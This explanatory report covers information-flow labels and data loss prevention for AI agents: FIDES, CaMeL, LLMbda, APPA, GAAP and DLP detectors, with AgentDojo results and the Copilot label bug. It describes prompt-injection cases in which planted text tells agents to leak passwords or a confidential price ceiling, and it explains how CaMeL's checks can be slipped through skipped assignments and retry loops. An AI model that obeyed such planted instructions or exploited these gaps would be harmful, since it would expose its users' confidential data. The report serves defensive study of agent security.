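TaintDroid (2010), a tool for mobile phones, does only this kind of tracking. It marks data such as the user's location as secret and detects when an app sends marked data to a third party. An app could avoid detection by testing the location and sending a different fixed message for each city. Schoepe and colleagues accept that ignoring implicit flows is most dangerous when an attacker writes the program, because the attacker can then choose which kind of flow to use. But a tracker that ignores implicit flows doesn't have to analyse code that never runs.

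Some evidence suggests that this is a reasonable trade for ordinary code. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) studied security problems in JavaScript programs and found that simple taint tracking was enough for most of them. For some privacy-related code, the tracker also had to take account of tests. But the researchers found no evidence that tracking hidden implicit flows, which come from skipped code as in Fenton's example, would reveal problems that simpler methods missed.

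### Deliberate releases

Many useful programs have to reveal something about a secret. A login page violates noninterference just by telling you whether your password was right, because the answer depends on the stored password. Declassification permits such a release by deliberately lowering a confidentiality label, with authorisation.

Schoepe and colleagues define a program with declassification as secure if an observer can learn more about the secret only when the program makes a marked release. In their example, a server receives a request that contains a password. It removes the password, declassifies the rest, and writes that to the log. This meets the definition because the log entry reveals nothing beyond what the server has already released. Logging the whole request would violate it because the log would also reveal the password.

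This guarantee depends on correct decisions about what to release. If the function that removes passwords missed one in an unusual field, the server would declassify it with the rest of the request, and the program would still count as secure.

Declassification is also awkward to express in Denning's lattice. A company might want secrets to reach the public only through a censor. But if secret data may flow to the censor and the censor's data may flow to the public, transitivity lets secret data flow directly to the public. Goguen and Meseguer didn't assume transitivity, so their policies can require information to pass through a particular channel. They also objected to the usual workaround, a "trusted process" with permission to break the rules, and thought it safer to specify exactly what such a process may do.

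### Programs that never finish

A program can leak a secret by failing to finish. Suppose a program loops forever if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise prints "done". Anyone who waits long enough for the message can work out the bit. Many guarantees are termination-insensitive, which means they permit this kind of leak. The simplest such definition compares only pairs of runs that both finish, so the looping program passes.

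Garby and colleagues note that most information flow systems tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run in this way. The leak becomes serious if somebody can run the program repeatedly. If each run tests a different bit of a 32-bit secret, 32 runs reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues warn about an outer loop that retries a blocked program without tracking what the attempts reveal, because each retry can leak another bit.

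One run can reveal much more if the program produces output before it stops. Denning and Denning describe a program that keeps adding a secret number to a running total and writes the number of additions to a public file, until the total is too large for the machine to store. Suppose the secret is 4,200, the price ceiling in thousands of euros, and the largest number the machine can store is 1,000,000. The last entry in the file will then be 238. A reader can calculate from this that the ceiling is between 4.185 and 4.201 million euros, which leaves 17 possibilities in whole thousands.

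Clarkson and Schneider discuss a termination-insensitive definition under which two runs count as equivalent if one run's public output is the beginning of the other's. The adding program satisfies it, because every run writes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only the stopping point depends on the secret. Denning and Denning's basic compiler check would also have missed this leak. They proposed turning off interruptions, such as the one for an oversized total, unless the programmer declares what should happen when they occur. The compiler can then check the consequences.

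Programs can also leak information through their running time or power consumption. Denning and Denning left these covert channels out of their guarantee because the information doesn't pass through anything the program stores.

### Counting the leak in bits

Any leak, however small, violates noninterference, so a login page fails the test just as a program that prints the password does. Measuring leaks in bits distinguishes the two. If a deterministic program has $N$ possible public outputs, one run reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits about the secret on average. Fenton's program has two possible outputs and reveals one bit, which is the whole secret.

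A login page also has two possible answers, but it usually reveals far less. Suppose the secret is a random four-digit PIN and someone guesses once. A wrong guess rules out one of 10,000 possibilities, which reveals about 0.00014 bits. A right guess reveals the whole PIN, about 13.3 bits, but has only a one in 10,000 chance. On average, a guess reveals about 0.0015 bits.

The average is small only because the guesser gets one try. Someone with unlimited tries would eventually find the PIN, so the login page also needs a limit on guesses. The number of bits doesn't measure harm either. Whether a company is about to go bankrupt is a single bit, but it could be worth more to an outsider than thousands of bits of its other records.

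All these methods of tracking flows rely on knowing which inputs each operation uses. You can tell this from a line of code such as `z := x + y`, but not from the output of an agent's language model.

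## How do security labels decide which tool calls an agent may make?

One rule for ordinary programs is to treat everything a program writes as if it depended on everything it has read. This rule works even when nobody can tell which inputs shaped an output, and FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies it to the language model. The rule alone soon blocks almost everything, so much of FIDES's design is meant to limit what the model reads.

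### From tool result to tool call

FIDES gives every tool result an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. A tool can label a whole result or each field separately, so an email's sender field can be labeled trusted and its text untrusted. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally count as trusted and public.

The application also keeps a label for the context as a whole. Whenever a message enters the context, the application joins the message's label to the context's. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads the contract, which is trusted and open only to the purchasing and legal departments ($P$ and $L$), and then a supplier's web page, which is untrusted and open to everyone. The context label becomes

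$$(\text{trusted}, \{P, L\}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{everyone}) = (\text{untrusted}, \{P, L\})$$

From then on, everything the model produces carries this label, including tool calls and their arguments. A request for a quote carries the label even if it mentions nothing from the contract or the page.

Before a tool call runs, a policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, compares the labels with the rules for that tool. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. If only the permitted-flow rule applies, a planted instruction can still steer the agent, but the agent can't send a confidential price ceiling to a supplier who may not read it.

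Whether the rules stop accidental leaks depends on how a company combines them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an outgoing message if it satisfies either rule, on the grounds that when an agent discloses something in a trusted context, the user presumably wanted it to. But the purchasing assistant might read only the company's own contract and then email Brandt the ceiling to be helpful. The engine would allow the email because the assistant's context is trusted. To stop this leak, the engine has to enforce the permitted-flow rule even when the context is trusted.

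Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the permitted-flow rule catching a mistake. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them. Alex is the only person on both emails, so once the agent has read them, the engine stops it from answering Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send the reply automatically. The article's sample policy for Teams messages allows any message from a trusted context, so a company that copied it would lose this protection whenever the agent had read only trusted data.

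### Hiding data from the planner

FIDES lets the planner, the part of an agent that chooses the next action, pass data along without loading it into its context. If a tool result has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and adds only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`, to the context. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the planner calls the messaging tool with the variable's name as the message, and FIDES inserts the text just before the call runs. Any instructions planted in the emails never enter the planner's context, so it stays trusted. The text keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

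Many tasks require reading the data. For these, FIDES uses a quarantined model that has no tools. Separating the planner from this model is the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The planner can use the quarantined model to summarise the emails, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable with the labels of everything the quarantined model read. An attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by planting a request in an email for an empty one.

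Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the contents of a variable. The planner can read the whole variable and take on its label, or it can query the quarantined model and restrict the type of answer. For example, it can ask whether the emails contain a meeting request and allow only yes or no. That answer can't contain an instruction and reveals at most one bit. FIDES adds the answer type to the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

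### The supplier search under FIDES

A purchasing assistant with labels but no variables has to fetch the suppliers' pages before it opens the contract, because each fetch sends a web address to an outside server, and after reading the contract it may not send anything outside the company. Even if the assistant follows this order, the engine then blocks every email to a supplier, since the context now includes the contract.

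Now suppose FIDES hides the contract and the pages in variables. The planner can write the same request to Adler, Brandt and Corvo, using addresses from the company's own supplier list. It has read neither the budget ceiling nor any outside text, so the emails satisfy both rules and reveal nothing about the ceiling. If one page contains a request for the ceiling, the quarantined model might follow it and include the ceiling in its output. That output carries the contract's label, so the engine does not let it go to a supplier.

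But the employee asked for quotes only from suitable suppliers. The planner can have the quarantined model compare each price with the ceiling and answer yes or no. These answers also carry the contract's label, so once the planner inspects them, the engine blocks the email to Adler unless the employee approves it or the policy makes an exception for yes-or-no answers.

With such an exception, Adler and Brandt receive emails and Corvo does not, which reveals up to two bits about the ceiling. A company might accept that, but the same exception would let the planner ask whether the ceiling is above four million, then whether it is above 4.1 million, and so on. Twenty-three yes-or-no answers can identify any whole number of euros up to about 8.4 million. The policy therefore needs to limit both the number of answers and the size of each. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from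 a single run whether an answer that passed this way was an intended release or a leak.

### The guarantee and the tests

Costa and colleagues prove that such labelled agents can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out explicit flows but permits implicit ones. Suppose the assistant downloads a public quotation form from a website, and FIDES stores it in a variable because the site is untrusted. The assistant then reads the contract and sends the form to Adler and Brandt but not to Corvo. The permitted-flow rule allows both emails because anyone may read the form, but the choice of recipients reveals something about the ceiling. Costa and colleagues rejected the stronger guarantee, noninterference, because it would in effect forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

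The proof assumes the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same context. Real models usually generate text partly at random. The label check works the same way for them, but the proof doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from how often an agent makes each choice. The guarantee also assumes that labels are correct and tools behave as described, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

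Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. They used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an agent without labels, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never with the checks on. The benchmark's own scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but in these the policy either blocked the action or did not forbid the attack.

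The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the agent without labels completed 84% of tasks, the agent with labels but no variables completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worse on travel because the policy already let many travel tools run in untrusted contexts, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. The rules made some other failures unavoidable, such as those on several banking tasks that ask the agent to read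 a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule forbids.

AgentDojo tests whether agents resist planted instructions, so the zero in these results is weak evidence about accidental leaks. The argument that labels prevent accidental leaks depends mainly on the rules and on whether someone has labelled the data correctly.

### Labels in a real product

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack much like the one on GitHub's MCP connection. A public bug report contains an instruction to open a file of passwords and post it as a comment. FIDES labels the report untrusted and public. The agent may read the password file, but reading this private file makes the context private, so the engine blocks the public comment.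 The developer can set the engine to request a person's approval instead of blocking the call.

By default, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If the manufacturer forgot to label its contract reader, the ceiling would enter the context as public data, and the engine would let the assistant email it to anyone. Microsoft lists this among the feature's limitations and asks developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. That change would help against planted instructions, but it wouldn't protect the ceiling unless unlabelled data also counted as private.

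A similar problem arises if the employee types the ceiling into the request, because FIDES normally labels the whole request public.

The release also sorts data into three levels (public, private and user identity) instead of listing who may read it. With a fixed limit of "public" on the email tool, the purchasing assistant couldn't send contract terms to its own legal department. An experimental gateway that Microsoft published separately can check lists of readers. For example, it can compare the members of a Teams channel with the people allowed to read the message. It can also treat links to unapproved servers as public channels, which would cover the image requests that leaked data from Copilot.

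### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also uses the dual-model pattern, but its planner writes a program before it sees any results. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner reads only the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The planner never reads that text, so instructions planted there can't reach it.

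A fixed plan can still send the right document to the wrong person. Suppose the plan is to find Brandt's address on a web page and send a delivery schedule there. An attacker who changes the address on the page redirects the schedule without altering the plan. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to that tool's policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that the protection is only as good as these functions, because no single rule covers all tools.

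Tracking data through code has an advantage over tracking it through a model, because the interpreter can identify which values each line uses, including lines that test a condition. If the program contains the line "if the price is within the ceiling, send the email", the interpreter detects that the email depends on the ceiling and blocks the email. When the planner in FIDES makes the same decision, there is no such line of code for FIDES to examine.

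Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 71% with the checks off and 37.5% with them on. Another group of researchers found that CaMeL completed only seven of the 21 Slack tasks with its checks on.

### Two gaps in CaMeL

CaMeL can miss a leak through a skipped assignment, as in Fenton's program. Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with a bank balance, but it could happen in an ordinary purchasing plan too:

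```
skip = False
if price > ceiling:
    skip = True
if not skip:
    send_email(supplier, request)
```

Adler's price is within the ceiling, so the program never runs the third line, `skip` stays public, and the email goes out. For Corvo, the program sets `skip` to true and sends no email. Emails therefore go to exactly the suppliers whose prices are within the ceiling, even though CaMeL would have blocked the more direct version of the same plan.

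The other gap is outside the program, in the ordinary Python loop that asks the planner for a new plan when one fails. Each attempt starts with clean labels, so whether the policy blocked it can reveal another bit of a secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner, which reduces the risk but provides no formal guarantee.

An attacker can't easily exploit either gap, because planted text doesn't reach the planner that writes the code. The gaps matter more as evidence that even a carefully designed tracker can fail to enforce its own rules. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler bug in CaMeL's code that makes an untrusted value trusted when it is inserted into text.

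### A proof that covers random choices

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its programs can question a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model has written. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. If a program tries to change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, LLMbda stops the run, because the change would reveal which branch ran. This closes the first gap. LLMbda closes the second by requiring the retry loop to be part of the labelled program.

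Their main theorem is a version of noninterference for programs that make random choices and may not finish. Let $\mu(x)$ and $\nu(x)$ be the probabilities that an outsider sees output $x$ under two different secrets. Each set of probabilities adds up to less than 1 if the program sometimes stops without an output. The theorem guarantees that some third set of probabilities $\omega$ exists with

$$\mu(x) \le \omega(x), \quad \nu(x) \le \omega(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \quad \sum_x \omega(x) \le 1$$

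Suppose an agent emails Adler with probability 0.9 under one ceiling and 0.8 under another, and otherwise stops. An $\omega$ that gives the email probability 0.9 satisfies the condition. If the agent instead emailed Adler with probability 0.9 under one ceiling and Brandt with probability 0.8 under the other, $\omega$ would have to add up to at least 1.7, which the theorem rules out. If a program always finishes, $\mu$ and $\nu$ must be identical.

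The remaining leak comes from runs that stop. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is at most the average probability of stopping. This distance is half the sum of the differences between them. In the permitted example, the probabilities of stopping are 0.1 and 0.2, so the limit is 0.15, and the actual distance is 0.05.

The proofs were checked by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and they describe the same program that runs the agent. The theorem covers agents that generate code as they run, and it holds even if the model's answers are malicious. It still depends on correct labels at the sources and correct checks at the sinks.

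On the banking tasks, the agent Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs across three models. Both failures involved a task in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task did not require the tools the attacker needed, so writing the plan first was generally enough to stop the attack, and the labels were hardly tested.

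Without attacks, Randori completed 75% of runs with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with its checks on. Part of the advantage comes from looser rules, since Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planner endorse untrusted data (relabel it as trusted). With Qwen3.7-plus, removing this permission cut completion from 75% to 62.5%. A separate theorem shows that changing these integrity labels doesn't weaken the confidentiality guarantee.

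### Label creep

An agent's context label can only become stricter as the agent reads. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that, as a result, no further reading can unblock a message once the label has blocked it.

If Cyberhaven's documents had been labelled as internal, a permitted-flow rule would have blocked the marketing reports in all 87 runs that leaked. It would also have blocked the reports that didn't leak anything if the agents had read those documents first. A label can't show that a report contains only the facts the company meant to publish, so someone would have to declassify each report.

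Girrens and Wang tried to avoid the problem by planning before reading. SPA's planner writes a complete plan, and a checker follows the labels through it before any tool runs. The checker examines both branches of every test, which avoids CaMeL's problem with skipped assignments. The planner gets only one attempt per request, so a retry loop can't leak anything. But the checker would reject the supplier plan because the emails depend on the ceiling.

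The results suggest that planning first does little to limit label creep. On AgentDojo, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without flow control and 29.0% with it, a drop of almost half. The attack tested succeeded in four of 949 runs without flow control and in none with it. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop in completed tasks mostly to integrity checks, because ordinary tasks often require an agent to act on outside data.

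APPA gives a blocked agent a list of permitted ways to continue. The agent might have to complete a missing step, obtain approval for that exact call, or pass the data through an approved filter that removes the secrets. It can also read risky material in a temporary copy of the conversation, so the main conversation never takes on the material's label. The copy returns only a form with fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level. Whoever sets up the agent still has to decide whether to trust those values, since text planted in the material could make the severity wrong.

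APPA also treats an unlabelled tool more cautiously than Agent Framework does. It marks the tool's result as unknown and lets the agent keep working, but it blocks the call if a later check requires the missing label and no approved method can supply it.

On 20 simulated corporate workflows, APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs without a successful attack. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46%, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of their runs. These results aren't a fair measure of FIDES in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the workflows and wrote the FIDES policies, which left out several of the rules that the workflows tested, such as exact recipients. A comparison within APPA is more useful. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA's completion rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the list of ways to continue.

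Kolluri and colleagues use a different measure of how much labels restrict an agent. Many commercial agents ask for approval before every consequential action, so the researchers compare how often each kind of agent has to ask. By this measure, labels give an agent more freedom. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent without labels needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Labels alone reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8.

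The agent Prudentia knows the labels and rules and takes them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each later action. For an email listing ten jobs, it can ask once instead of ten times. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. These figures are based on the assumption that people approve the right actions.

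Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify data in advance, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. The purchasing assistant would still have to ask the user about each email that its labels blocked.

### Labels that last

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a note can lose the security label of its source. Suppose an agent summarizes a malicious web page and saves the summary as a note. A signature on the note can show that the agent wrote it, but not that the page was trustworthy. Weeks later, the agent might retrieve the note and follow an instruction that came from the page.

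Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, keep a record of which earlier entries influenced each new one and how strongly. If every link back to an outside source is stronger than a set threshold, the new entry counts as untrusted, and the agent may not use it to justify a sensitive action. The estimates of influence are the weak point. In one of their tests, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a strength of only

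$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first link but miss the fifth, so the agent would treat the last note as trusted. A lower threshold catches longer chains but also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

In a small test with a deliberately vulnerable agent, all six banking attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. MemLineage tracks only whether data is trustworthy, so it wouldn't stop the purchasing assistant from saving the ceiling in a note and emailing it a month later. SPA covers that case by storing each result with both labels and showing later planners only a description of the result.

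### Labels on tools and permissions from users

A company can avoid much of the work of labelling every piece of data by labelling tools instead. Microsoft suggests using the descriptions that tools already have in MCP. An engine could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, allow a tool that reads from the open web only when its arguments are public, and ask a person about any tool that can destroy something. It could also treat everything from the open web as untrusted and everything behind a login as private.

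Labeling a whole tool is imprecise. The manufacturer's file reader opens both the contract and the delivery schedule, which Brandt may see. Both files get the tool's label, so the engine either blocks the schedule or allows the ceiling. GitHub's MCP server takes a middle course and labels files by repository. Files from private repositories are labeled private and trusted, and those from public ones are labeled public and untrusted.

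*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that lets the user decide. GAAP stores private items by name and records who may receive each one. For example, a user might allow an airline to have their passport number. When a tool call would send an item to somebody new, GAAP asks the user and saves the answer for later tasks. Annotations on each tool list who sees its arguments. Saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to both the email provider and the recipient.

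GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures. If an airline has received a passport number, GAAP treats any later message from the airline as possibly containing it. So before the agent forwards a check-in confirmation from the airline to a friend, GAAP checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the passport number. FIDES and CaMeL don't keep a record of disclosures from one task to the next.

This approach suits accidental leaks because it doesn't depend on why the agent tries to send the data. GAAP doesn't assume that the model or the user's prompt is trustworthy, and it needs no labels for trustworthy data. In the tests by Stanley and colleagues, it blocked every attempt to extract private data and reduced the rate of completed tasks by at most 10%. It doesn't stop planted text from making the agent do other harm, such as deleting a file.

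An employee using the purchasing assistant could record that the legal department may receive the ceiling but suppliers may not. The employee would have to refer to the ceiling by name rather than give its value in the prompt, because GAAP treats the prompt as public. The protection would also depend on the employee's answers, which may become careless after many questions.

GAAP relies on tools with fixed, well-described functions. Stanley and colleagues exclude coding agents, which write their own commands as they go, leaving an annotator little to describe in advance. The agents in PixelLeak worked this way from the command line. Labels in Agent Framework would have a similar problem with such agents. If nobody had labelled the screenshot tool, the images would have counted as public, and the engine would have let the agents upload them.

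## What does data loss prevention catch when the sender is an agent?

FIDES and CaMeL track private data from the moment an agent reads it. Data loss prevention (DLP) instead inspects data when it is about to leave, regardless of who or what wrote it. Companies already use DLP on employees' email and laptops, so many could extend that software to their agents.

### From inventory to response

A company setting up DLP first inventories its sensitive data. It then chooses detectors to recognise this data, inspection points where the detectors run, and a response to each kind of match.

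The US standards agency NIST lists "prevent exfiltration" among the security controls in its catalogue SP 800-53. The control covers both accidental and deliberate removal of data, so it applies to a helpful agent that leaks data by mistake as much as to a hijacked one. NIST suggests placing defences at endpoints such as laptops, at the network's outer boundary, and at managed interfaces between systems. These defences include data loss prevention tools, monitoring for unusual volumes of traffic, and disconnecting outside connections that nobody needs. The control also requires regular tests of whether data can get out.

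A data loss prevention (DLP) rule usually checks both what a message contains and who is sending or receiving it. One of Microsoft's example rules notifies the sender when a message to somebody outside the organisation contains a confidential customer form. A company can exempt its legal department from a rule, or let a sender override a warning by giving a business reason. The vendor miniOrange offers four responses to a match: block, log, alert and quarantine.

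### How the detectors work

The simplest detector searches for a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row. Many order numbers also have 16 digits, so a detector for payment cards usually adds the Luhn test, a checksum built into card numbers. The test doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

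Take 4485 3647 3952 7352, a sample number from Microsoft's documentation. The digits to double are 4, 8, 3, 4, 3, 5, 7 and 5, which become 8, 7, 6, 8, 6, 1, 5 and 1. Adding the other eight digits gives

$$(8+7+6+8+6+1+5+1) + (4+5+6+7+9+2+3+2) = 42 + 38 = 80$$

so the number passes. If the last digit were 3, the total would be 81 and the number would fail. One random number in ten passes, so the test removes about 90% of the false matches with random 16-digit numbers. It can't show whether a card is real or whether the recipient is entitled to the number.

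Exact matching searches for particular values from the company's own records. The company converts each value into a hash, a string that is always the same for a given value but is impractical to reverse, and puts the hashes in a table. The detector hashes words in an outgoing message and looks for the results in the table, so the company never has to give the vendor the original records. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, a table can have up to 100 million rows, and the company can refresh it daily. Netskope's *Select an Exact Match File* describes a similar method.

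Microsoft's version first searches for a main value that follows a known pattern, rather than looking up every word. It then checks nearby for supporting values from the same row. The manufacturer could use amounts of money as the main value and the item's name as the supporting value. An email that mentioned both "4,200,000" and "pump housings" would then match, while an email about office rent with the same amount would not.

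A document fingerprint recognises a standard form by its wording. The company uploads a blank copy, and Microsoft's software stores a hash of the text. The company can also choose how much of the form's wording a file must contain to count as a match, from 30% to 90%. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but raises more false alarms. The detector can't read password-protected files or files that contain only images, so it would have missed PixelLeak's screenshots.

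Trained classifiers learn from examples what a type of document looks like, so one trained on contracts could recognise a contract that follows no standard form. Microsoft's guide to reducing false positives, which includes *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching*, recommends trained classifiers for "complex content" that patterns and exact matching don't suit.

In the last method, the detector reads a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", that a person or a program has given to a file or email. It doesn't examine the text, so it works even if the text contains nothing that a pattern could recognise, provided the label is correct.

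There are few independent measurements of how accurate these detectors are in use. Microsoft says in its documentation that fingerprints with low or medium thresholds produce "few to zero false negatives", but gives no figures. How a detector works is a better guide to what it will miss than the available accuracy data.

### Three routes, five detectors

The table shows which detectors could catch the purchasing assistant copying the price ceiling into an email, rewording it, or revealing it through its choice of suppliers.

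| Detector | Copied figure | Reworded figure | Choice of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Only by flagging every similar amount | Unlikely | No |
| Exact match | Yes, if the table includes that way of writing it | No | No |
| Fingerprint | Only if much of the contract's standard wording is copied too | No | No |
| Trained classifier | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Sensitivity label | Only if the email or an attachment carries the label | Only if the email carries the label | Only if the emails carry the label |

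Of these methods, exact matching is the best at catching the copied figure, but its success depends on how the assistant writes the number. Microsoft's software can ignore differences in punctuation, so "4200000" could match "4,200,000". To catch "4.2 million", the company would have to add that version to the table. No list could include every approximation, and comparing hashes doesn't reveal similar values, because two almost identical values have completely different hashes.

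A trained classifier is more likely to catch "we have a little over four million", since it doesn't need the exact words. But a request for a quote is supposed to discuss prices, so the classifier would have to distinguish a secret limit from a price the company is willing to disclose, and the wording may not show which it is.

A detector that searches the wording of the emails can't catch the choice of suppliers. Monitoring traffic volume wouldn't help either, because two emails to suppliers are normal.

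### What changes when an agent writes the message

A sensitivity label belongs to a particular file or email, but agents often write new files and emails. Microsoft warns that new content from Agent 365, its system for managing agents, doesn't inherit the labels of the items it came from. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads a contract labelled "Confidential" and summarises it in an email. The email has no label, so a rule that blocks confidential attachments lets it through. FIDES would give the summary the contract's restrictions automatically. Sensitivity labels in office software resemble the labels used in taint tracking, but unless they are copied to new content, they protect the original document rather than the information in it.

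An employee can also get around a contract's label by retyping the text, but an agent writes new text from old documents as an ordinary part of its job. A detector that recognised only whole files would have missed most of the open-weight models' leaks in Cyberhaven's test.

The structure of a tool call lets a DLP rule check the recipient and the message separately, which makes inspection easier in one respect. But an argument can be sensitive even when it looks ordinary. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of someone asking a home assistant about the weather at their doctor's office. The assistant sends the exact coordinates to a weather service, which could work out from repeated requests when the person goes to the doctor.

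In preliminary tests of a prototype home agent, Shabista and colleagues found that most tool calls leaked personal or sensitive details in their arguments. They didn't give a rate, and a home assistant may need to send such details more often than an office agent. To reduce these leaks, they use a program on a Raspberry Pi that intercepts each outgoing request and makes its contents less specific. For the weather request, it could round the coordinates to a tenth of a degree, which would hide the doctor's office within an area about 11 kilometres from north to south and still give a useful forecast. Rounding works less well for the price ceiling, because even "about four million" would leak confidential information.

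Agents can also send far more messages than people do, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more alarms than anyone can review.

What data loss prevention catches also depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Microsoft distinguishes agents that inherit a user's policies from agents that have their own identity. If the purchasing assistant acts as an employee in the legal department, it may get an exception meant for a lawyer who knows when to send a contract. Giving the assistant its own identity lets the company write stricter rules for it. Warnings are also a weaker safeguard for agents, because they depend on the sender stopping to reconsider, which Cyberhaven's agents often didn't do.

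### Rules for office assistants

Existing DLP rules don't automatically cover agents. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that agents' prompts and responses don't pass through the same channels as the activity DLP normally inspects, so a company has to include its agents in the policies explicitly. Even then, what the company can control depends on the product. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* shows that some types of agent support DLP and sensitivity labels, while others support only the classification of data. (Purview is Microsoft's data protection software.)

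A company can set three kinds of data loss prevention rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot. One stops Copilot from answering a prompt that contains a chosen type of sensitive information, such as a card number. Another lets Copilot answer but stops it from using such a prompt for a web search. The third stops Copilot from using files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels in its answers. Microsoft introduced the label rule in November 2024 and scheduled the general release of the prompt rule for March and April 2026.

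The prompt rules check only what the user types, not files uploaded with the prompt. They would have done little against EchoLeak, where the private data came from material that Copilot retrieved. The label rule is more useful there, because Copilot can't put a file's contents into an image address if it never reads them. But the rule covers only files stored in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive, files open in an Office program, and emails sent since the start of 2025, and it doesn't cover calendar invitations.

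Microsoft also provides a default policy for prompts. It starts in simulation mode, so it records matches but doesn't block anything until an administrator changes the setting.

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when a DLP policy should have excluded them. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's notices, customers first reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on February 3 and was rolling out a fix by February 10.

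Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The company said users had written the affected emails themselves, and nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. McMahon reported in *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* that the notice also appeared on a support site for health service workers in England. The health service said no patient information had been exposed. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's notices don't give the number of organisations or emails affected.

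The labels and the policy were correct, but the software didn't apply the policy in two folders. On this evidence, the fault was a failed safeguard rather than a leak to outsiders. The same fault would have been more dangerous in an agent that could also send email, because the confidential text would have been in the agent's context when it wrote to somebody else.

The regular tests that NIST requires are a good way to find such faults. Office365ITPros describes a simple test run after the fix. The tester sent a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Repeating this test in every mail folder before release would probably have revealed the problem.

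### Gateways between agents and tools

Some companies now route tool calls through a gateway, a program that receives each call from the agent and either passes it to the tool or blocks it. Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners* (2026) lists products that control or check tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. One of them, agentgateway, began inspecting tool results by default in October 2026, which allows it to check data before the agent reads it.

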